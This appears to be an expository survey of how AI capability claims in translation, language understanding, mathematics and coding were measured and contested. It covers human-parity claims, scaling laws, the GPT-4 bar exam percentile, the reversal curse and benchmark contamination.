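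Google reported that its new translation system cut errors by 60% on average. Bilingual raters scored sentences from 0 to 6 rather than counting mistakes, and the percentage is the share of the gap between the old system's score and human translators' score that the new system closed. For English to Spanish, the old system scored 4.885, the new one 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so the share was (5.428 − 4.885)/(5.504 − 4.885), or about 88%. For English to Chinese, it was about 59%. The sentences were simple, and the raters saw each one in isolation.

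### The 2018 parity claim

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators on the news test from WMT's 2017 contest. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations. That definition favors the machine, because a small or careless test may miss a real difference. The Swedish mammography trial, by contrast, set a limit in advance on how much worse the group with AI could do.

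Microsoft's raters were bilingual crowd workers who saw one sentence at a time. Later in 2018, Samuel Läubli and colleagues had professional translators compare human and machine translations from the same test. Some judged single sentences and others whole articles. The remaining answers in each column were ties.

| | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Machine conveys the meaning better | 50% | 37% |
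| Human conveys the meaning better | 41% | 52% |
| Machine reads better | 32% | 22% |
| Human reads better | 51% | 50% |

The human and machine translations did not differ significantly in how well they conveyed the meaning of single sentences, but the human translation was significantly better for whole articles. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could translate a name one way early in an article and another way later. Each sentence looks fine alone, so a reader can notice the inconsistency only by reading both.

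Antonio Toral and colleagues, also in 2018, looked at where the Chinese text came from. About half of the test articles had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the contest. Translated text tends to be plainer and more regular than original writing, which makes it easier to translate back. The human translations were better than Microsoft's on articles first written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on the others. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than non-experts did.

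A later joint paper by the critics, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in Microsoft's. The choice of raters still matters. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirmed that crowd workers mark human translators down for wording that departs from a reference translation, and prefer literal machine output.

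*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) retested three claims from WMT's 2019 contest under similar conditions, and the one for English to German still held.

### The contests of 2024 to 2026

WMT has since adopted most of the changes its critics asked for. In 2025 every source text was originally written in its own language, raters saw each passage within its document, and most raters were translators, linguists or vetted bilingual speakers. Machine translation systems did better under these stricter conditions than they had in 2018. Kocmi and colleagues found that the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

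That result needs careful interpretation, because the contest compares systems with one commissioned translation, which may not be the best a person could do. Raters who look for errors may also score a safe translation above one that captures the author's voice. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this as one reason why fiction, surprisingly, got the highest scores.

How long raters look also matters. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators assess the human version and the output of seven strong systems for the English-to-Russian texts from the 2024 contest. The professionals spent more than six minutes on each passage and found 4.66 errors, whereas the contest's raters had spent a median of 34 seconds and found 0.65.

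| | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 80.8 | 87.1 |
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 |

The two best systems preserved the meaning better than the human translator, who wrote better Russian. On the same texts, the contest's ratings showed no clear difference between the human and six of the seven systems. Popov and most of the team work at Yandex, whose system was among those rated, but it finished behind the human translation on both scales. The professionals also used a new scoring scheme, so time and skill may not explain all of the difference between their ratings and the contest's. Time and skill probably explain most of it, since another group that used the contest's scheme, but had to meet stricter language requirements, found five times as many errors as the contest's raters.

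In Kanojia and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2026 contest, human translators who worked from scratch ranked first. People who corrected machine output ranked second or eighth, depending on whether the average gave equal weight to documents or to passages. The ranking is rough because raters saw different documents for different systems.

An AI judge ranked the translations differently. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), the corrected translations had the best average rank, 1.3, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. Developers increasingly rely on such judges. Cohere, for example, used GPT-5.6 Sol to score its own translation model on the 2026 texts because older automatic measures no longer track human ratings well. Its report, *North Small Translate* (2026), describes the 2024 test as mostly solved by the best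 systems and the 2026 test as much harder.

### Languages with little training data

Nearly all the parity claims concern languages with huge amounts of translated text. For the 2025 contest, Kocmi and colleagues also included Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. The best system averaged 11.5 out of 100 on English to Maasai. On the other 13 pairs scored on this scale, the best system for each pair averaged between 82.0 and 94.5. Scores from different raters aren't strictly comparable, and the four Maasai raters agreed very little, but a 70-point gap is hard to explain by differences in rater taste.

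The 94.5 was for Bhojpuri, another language with little training data. One possible reason is that Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi, which has plenty of training text, while Maasai has no comparable relative.

Automatic quality measures can also give high scores to translations in a larger neighbouring language instead of the intended one. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate the 2026 documents and used such measures to pick the best version of each. For 54 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, the chosen version was in the wrong language, nearly always fluent Russian. For Belarusian this happened 63 times, mostly with Ukrainian.

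Penalizing output in the wrong language removed all of these cases, and most of the remaining Kazakh and Armenian translations came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters scored the Kazakh translations 78.4 and the Armenian ones 81.0, within about three points of the strongest systems in the contest. Belarusian translations scored only 67.5, nine points behind those systems.

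## Answering questions and following instructions in text

Until about 2018, most language software did only one job, such as translation. A program that answered questions about a passage could not also judge whether a film review was favourable, because each job needed its own design and its own labelled examples. By March 2023 a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4, could do both from a plain request, and OpenAI reported that it had scored around the top 10% on a simulated American bar exam. The ability was real, but many of the scores used to describe it were less reliable, because some tests measured less than their names implied and some compared the model with an unsuitable group of people.

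### Filling in hidden words

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a transformer that Google trained to fill in blanks. The network had to predict a random 15% of the tokens in each passage. Google replaced most of these with a blank, swapped some for a random token and left the rest unchanged, because the network would later have to work on text without blanks. The loss was the same negative logarithm as in CLIP's training. If the correct word in "the actor ___ the judge" is "paid" and the network gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

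BERT was trained on text from books and Wikipedia, and its larger version had 340 million weights. For each new task, its developers added one output layer and fine-tuned the whole network, which took at most an hour on a single Google AI chip. BERT set records on eleven tasks.

BERT's attention covered the words on both sides of a gap, while that of OpenAI's GPT, from the same year, excluded later words. The smaller version of BERT was about the same size as GPT and averaged 79.6 on a set of standard tasks, against GPT's 75.1, so access to both sides probably helps with classification. But unlike a model that predicts the next word, BERT has no natural way to write text, and most of the famous later models were of the GPT kind.

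### Scaling laws

The next gains came mostly from size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from about a thousand to more than a billion weights and recorded how well each predicted the next token. When text was plentiful, the loss L of a model with N weights followed a simple curve:

L = (constant / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters, N, multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.9, which raises the typical probability the model gives the right token from e^−2.0 = 13.5% to e^−1.9 = 15.0%. Doubling the amount of text multiplies the loss by about 0.94, and using ten times the computing power, if used well, multiplies it by about 0.89. These are small gains for large increases in scale. But the curves held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate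 the loss of a huge model from cheap experiments with small ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly made their models larger without adding more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

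Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice was wrong. Training works best when the step size shrinks on a schedule that matches the length of the run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with matching schedules and fitted the formula

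L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the cost of having too few weights, and the third is the cost of too little training. With a fixed budget, a developer can shrink one of these only by letting the other grow. The best balance was to increase weights and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight.

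Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.0 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per weight, training a model with N weights takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. The best N for the same amount of computation is therefore √(5.0 × 10²³ / 120), or about 65 billion weights, with 1.3 trillion tokens. DeepMind built a model close to that size, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. It took about as much computation to train as Gopher and beat it on nearly every test, although it was a quarter of the size.

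Hoffmann and colleagues note that they had only two comparable runs at that scale. The rule also leaves out the cost of running the model after training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, and some developers go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

Developers also can't predict from a smooth fall in the loss when a particular skill will appear. On a broad exam in 2020, three versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion weights scored about 25%, the same as guessing. The version with 175 billion weights scored 43.9%.

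### Examples in the prompt and human preferences

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 and a new way to give a model a task. The user writes a few examples and lets the model continue the text, instead of fine-tuning it. After "cold: hot, tall: short, early:", the most likely next word is "late". The weights don't change, so the examples affect the answer only through attention. One model could attempt thousands of tasks without a separate training set for each.

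A next-word model continues a text, which is often different from doing what the text asks. A question on the web may come from a list of questions, so another question is a plausible continuation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in a model called InstructGPT. People first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then compared several of the model's answers to the same request. From their choices, the team trained a second network to give each answer a score r, so that

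probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to write answers that get high scores.

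Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The InstructGPT model also followed explicit constraints in a request more reliably. These changes made it more useful, but training rewarded the answers that labellers preferred, and a labeller may prefer a fluent false answer if they don't check it.

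ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and GPT-4 combined next-word pretraining with this kind of feedback. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training text.

### GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU

Once one model could do many tasks, researchers wanted one number to rank models by.

| Benchmark | Contents | Human score | Progress of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (April 2018) | Nine tasks on sentences and pairs of sentences | 87.1 | 80.5 in October 2018, 88.4 by July 2019 |
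| SuperGLUE (May 2019) | Eight harder tasks | 89.8 | 89.9 in December 2020 |
| MMLU (September 2020) | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 89.8 (estimate for experts) | 43.9 for GPT-3, 67.6 by March 2022 |

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark designed to reward models that share general knowledge of language across tasks. Models' average score passed the human score in a little over a year, but the human score came from people without special training. The benchmark also had a separate set of sentences, written by experts to test particular features of language such as negation. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that models still reached only 0.42 on these sentences, on a correlation scale where people reached 0.80.

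The human score on SuperGLUE stood for about nineteen months before Microsoft's DeBERTa beat it by 0.1 points. According to the breakdown in *DeBERTa* (2020), people were better on five of the eight tasks, including both tasks on which they scored 100%. DeBERTa had the higher average because it led by about nine points on one task, which asks a reader to mark every correct answer in a list after reading a paragraph. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also noted that a higher average did not mean that machines had passed people on every task.

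*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises treating GLUE and SuperGLUE as measures of general language understanding, as their names imply. Both are collections of existing datasets, and nobody had shown that those datasets together measure it.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark, which tests more than the skills nearly every adult has. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from practice exams in law, medicine, physics and other subjects. Crowd workers got 34.5% right. The expert score of 89.8% is a rough estimate, based on the top 5% of real test-takers where the team could find their scores and on educated guesses elsewhere.

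GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU, with scores ranging from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations and then answer that (1 + 1) × 2 is 3. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, already above the 63.4% that a group of skilled forecasters had expected for June 2023. GPT-4 came close to the estimated score of human experts in 2023, and developers moved on to harder exams. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, omits MMLU but includes Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions, on which the model scored 74.2% with tools.

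### Inference by word overlap

One of GLUE's tasks is inference, or deciding whether a second sentence must be true if the first one is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were getting such examples right by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. That shortcut would also accept "The actor was paid by the judge" as proof that the actor paid the judge.

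The shortcut works well on the usual training data. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples in which the second sentence reused the words of the first and followed from it, and only 261 in which it reused the words but did not follow. The shortcut would give the right answer on 89% of them. About half of the 261 exceptions had a "not" in the first sentence only, so a model could handle those with another shortcut.

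McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates to test whether models had learned the skill or only the shortcut. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers tested BERT and three older models, all trained on the usual data. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. On the new pairs, all four models were nearly always right when the answer was yes. When it was no, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the two sentences differed only by swapping subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

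Linguists got 97% of the pairs right, so the task was not impossible. Crowd workers got only 76%, but they did equally well on both kinds of pair, so they were not using the shortcut.

BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, since other tests showed that it could tell subjects from objects, but little in its training data required using it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the new kind to the 392,702 in the training set, BERT did very well on the new pairs and no worse on the ordinary test. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types missing from the added examples. When they left out valid passive sentences but kept invalid ones, BERT rejected every valid passive, apparently because it had learned to treat the passive as a sign that the answer was no.

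### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, has 200 points for multiple-choice questions and 200 for essays. The legal scholars Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito gave it to GPT-4. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a score of 297, and OpenAI reported 298, with 158 points from the multiple-choice part and 140 from the essays. Both scores are well above 270, which is enough to pass in most states that use the exam.

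OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam depends on which test-takers it is compared with. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no source for the figure in OpenAI's report. The closest match was a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez recalculated the percentile for three other groups.

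| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row is calculated from the one above it. He estimates that about 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. Among the 69% who pass, the share below GPT-4 is therefore (62 − 31)/69 = 45%. (His abstract gives 48%, the figure his tables list for a score of 300.) He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and had to infer its width from pass rates, so the percentiles could be off by a few points. The essay figure for those who passed is the roughest, because he had to assume that nobody passes the exam with a failing essay score.

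Martínez also tried to reproduce the scores themselves. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original runs. Its score varied with the prompt, from 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question to 79.5% when given worked examples and tailored instructions. Those scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles of July candidates.

He had less confidence in the essay score. The original team did not report using the official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers from Maryland, whose marks were unpublished, and at first they knew which essays GPT-4 had written.

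GPT-4 clearly improved on GPT-3.5, which scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates on the bar exam. But the exam is weak evidence about legal work. GPT-4 had been trained on a huge amount of legal text, which made the closed-book exam somewhat like an open-book one, and practising lawyers rarely answer multiple-choice questions.

### Invented facts

A next-word model produces likely text whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. After "She was born on", almost any date is a more probable continuation than an admission of ignorance. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, so its confidence was a poor guide to its errors. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up.

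By 2026 the leading models had stored far more facts, but they could not always retrieve them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and let it continue, or asked about the fact in that context. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it answered each question correctly more than half the time.

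GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed the recall test on 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer at once. Working through intermediate steps before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. The models would still be unable to recall roughly a tenth to a fifth of the facts. The recall test is strict, since a model fails it by getting one of four phrasings wrong, and the models could not search the web as many products now do. Fewer than 5% of the responses were partial, unattempted or impossible to grade, so a model that could not recall an answer nearly always gave a wrong one. The instructions told models to give only a short answer, which may have discouraged them from saying that they did not know.

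### Facts in reverse

Some of these recall failures depend on the direction of the question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the question gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, the model was right 96.7% of the time. When it had learned the name first, it almost never produced the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

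The failure to reverse a fact follows from the training method. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A but does not make A more likely after B. Larger models, more data and paraphrases of each fact did not help. A model can easily give the reverse when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the problem is how training stores the fact.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. When they named those parents and asked for the child, it was right 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in each order in the training text, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private people.

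Ordinary next-word training still failed to teach models to reverse facts in 2026. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. Models trained to predict the next word scored close to 0% on the missing direction. BERT, which learns by filling in blanks, reached 86% on invented celebrities. Google's Gemma 3, a small next-word model, reached 45% when each training example first showed the sentence with a word blanked out. Both gains vanished when training never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts rather than learn a general rule about reversing.

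*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports overcoming the failure another way, by changing only the training data. However, a model should not reverse every statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid reversal of "A is B". For example, a dog is an animal, but an animal need not be a dog.

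The largest models still have a milder form of this weakness. Calderon and colleagues found that they answered reversed questions correctly less often than direct ones, but did equally well on both when they could choose from a list. This means the models had learned the information. Intermediate steps helped most with the reversed questions.

### Abstract puzzles

Most exam questions resemble something in the training text. In 2019 François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to be unlike anything in that text. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, with numbers standing for colours, if 7 1 0 becomes 0 1 7 and 4 4 2 becomes 2 4 4, then 0 2 9 should become 9 2 0. The real grids are larger, and every puzzle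 has a different rule.

People solve most of these puzzles without preparation. By Chollet's account, GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, solved 5% in 2024. Scores on knowledge exams rose greatly over the same period, so scale alone had done little for this skill. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had also trained it on some of the public puzzles, as the rules allowed. ARC's organisers released a harder version in 2025, and as of 2026 the original puzzles no longer mark a limit of language models.

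### Paid freelance work

Most paid work takes longer than exams and puzzles and has many acceptable results instead of one right answer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, although leading models were already doing very well on exams.

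Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, so most of the rise came in a single release. Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten. The index counts a result only slightly worse than the professional's as a failure, so it does not measure how much time a person could save by correcting the agent's work.

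## Solving problems in mathematics and programming

Answers in mathematics and programming are unusually easy to check. A computer can compare a number with the answer key, run a program on test inputs or verify a formal proof line by line, so researchers rarely need the human raters who judge translations and pictures.

Deep learning systems have used this advantage in two ways. In some, a language model writes solutions in words or code, and a program marks the result. In others, a neural network guides a search through a huge number of candidates, and an ordinary program checks each one exactly. Language models produced most of the benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, while the searches found a few results that were new to mathematicians and programmers. By 2026 the two approaches had largely merged, and language models were finding computer-checkable proofs of famous conjectures.

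### Chain of thought

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers a word problem immediately, all the arithmetic must fit into that computation. Writing down intermediate results first lets the model use them, through attention, when it computes later tokens.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out their working by changing only the prompt. They put eight solved word problems before the question, each with a few sentences of working before its answer. One test question described a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. A model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

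The main test was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. It did not help models with far fewer than about 100 billion weights, which wrote fluent steps that made no sense and often scored worse than they did without it.

Two variations help to explain the gain. When the examples had a row of dots in place of the working, models did no better than when they answered at once, so extra tokens alone are not enough. Putting the working after the answer did not help either, which suggests that the answer depends on the steps before it. Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions with a right answer and found sound reasoning in 48. Of 50 with a wrong answer, 46% contained only a small slip, such as a calculation error.

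In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This works because correct solutions all lead to the same answer, while small slips lead to different wrong ones. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong numbers, about 16 of the 40 solutions will give the right answer and about 4 will give each wrong one, so the vote is nearly always right even though most of the solutions are wrong. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4%.

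Voting takes 40 times as much computing, and it fails if a model keeps making the same mistake. It also needs short answers that a program can compare, so it can't choose between two proofs.

### Minerva

In 2022 Google combined both techniques with specialised training in Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). The team preserved the formulas, which ordinary cleaning of web pages often destroys. They tested Minerva on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of 12,000 school mathematics problems.

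| Model with 540 billion weights | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8.8% | 56.5% |
| Minerva, one answer | 33.6% | 58.8% |
| Minerva, majority vote | 50.3% | 78.5% |

The best published score on MATH had been 6.9%. The extra training accounts for most of the gain on MATH, but nearly all of the gain on GSM8K came from voting. Minerva also scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, and a smaller version scored 57%, the national average in 2021.

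These scores count only the final answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked the working in a sample of 100 problems and estimated that about 8% of the smaller model's right answers came from faulty reasoning. On the hardest problems the estimate was about 30%, though it is based on at most 20 solutions.

The Minerva paper also checked whether test problems had leaked into the training data. None of the 100 problems the model solved most confidently appeared in the training pages most similar to them. Changing the wording or numbers of 20 problems it had solved did not clearly lower its accuracy. Minerva's weakness was arithmetic, which it had to do without a calculator. It got more than 80% of 10-digit additions right but only a little over 20% of 18-digit ones.

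### Codex and AlphaCode

Running a program is a better check than a vote. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model with 12 billion weights fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A related version powered GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot.

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 new programming problems, written by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem describes what a short function should do, and the model writes the function, which must pass every test for that problem, 7.7 on average. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none.

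With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved about 70%. To estimate this figure, the team drew n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k programs includes at least one that works:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five programs, two of them correct, and k = 2, the result is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Repeated attempts help most on hard problems. Codex solved one of the published examples only 0.5% of the time, but 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of including a working program.

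The 70% figure depends on having tests that can pick out the working program, and a programmer who asks for a new function often has none. A version of Codex with further training produced at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems, but it solved only 44.5% when it had to choose a program itself, by the probability it gave each one. Codex also did worse on longer tasks. When the team chained simple operations, such as changing a text to lower case and then removing every third character, each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three.

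DeepMind's AlphaCode took on harder problems and made far more attempts at each. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues entered it in simulated contests on Codeforces, a site where people write whole programs from long descriptions and hidden tests check them. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem and kept those that gave the right output on the examples in the description, which removed about 99% of them. It then ran the remaining programs on extra inputs generated by another network and grouped programs with identical outputs. Correct programs behave alike, so they tend to form the largest groups. AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to ten.

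In ten contests in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants, an average of 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode. It ranked in the top 21% in its best contest and the top 74% in its worst. The average depends on how quickly AlphaCode would have submitted its programs in a live contest. It is 48% under the team's most favourable assumptions and 77% under the least favourable. Overall, AlphaCode performed near the middle of a field of people who enter programming contests for fun, most of whom are probably better at such puzzles than the average programmer.

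The team guarded against leakage more carefully than most, using only training problems that were older than the test problems. It also found that in earlier collections of contest problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. Adding more tests reduced this to 4% in its own collection. Sampling more programs had diminishing returns. Going from a thousand programs per problem to a million raised the share of problems solved from 21.0% to 34.2%.

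### Repairing real software

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on this work, using 2,294 code changes selected from about 90,000 in 12 popular Python projects. Each selected change resolved a reported issue, such as a bug, and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. A model receives the issue's description and the code as it stood before the change. Its own change succeeds if the code then passes the new tests and still passes the old ones. The average project has 438,000 lines, and the average human change adds or removes 33.

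The best model in October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Part of the difficulty was finding the right place in the code. The models could not take in a whole project, so a keyword search chose which files to show them, and in almost half of the cases it found none of the files that needed changing. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% when given the right files and 5.9% when shown mainly the relevant lines. Fewer than half of its changes were in a form that the computer could apply to the code.

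Later systems worked as agents, which can search the files, run the tests and try again. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists faults in the original SWE-bench, including vague descriptions and tests so specific that they could reject a good repair. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team responded to these faults in 2024 with SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 issues. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 80.9% of them. This score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 2%, because the checked selection leaves out unfair tasks, but that can explain only a small part of the rise.

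In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after re-examining tasks that a strong model often failed. It found faulty tests in more than half of those tasks, and signs that leading models had seen some of the fixes during training. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues had found little sign of such leakage, since most models did about equally well on issues from before and after the start of that year. Scores on the benchmark have improved hugely, but small differences between the top scores no longer mean much.

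### New school problems

GSM8K had the same weakness, because its questions and answers were on the web. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) repeated the approach that Recht and colleagues had used for ImageNet. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

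The new problems were no harder for people. Given 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Other annotators tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

The worst-affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. On ImageNet, by contrast, every classifier lost more than 10 points. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

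Models that assigned higher probability to the old test questions also tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests leakage. Leakage is probably not the whole explanation, because developers can also tune a model to a benchmark by training it on similar questions or choosing the version that scores best.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested the same ability in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates, which a program filled with different names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of new versions. The drop was negligible for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, and larger for Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3 and Mathstral. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

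Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the variation between the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. The best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, but much of this could be chance. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically differ by about 16. Chance produces a smaller gap when some questions are much harder than others, but the variation is still weaker evidence of fragile reasoning than the drop in the average score.

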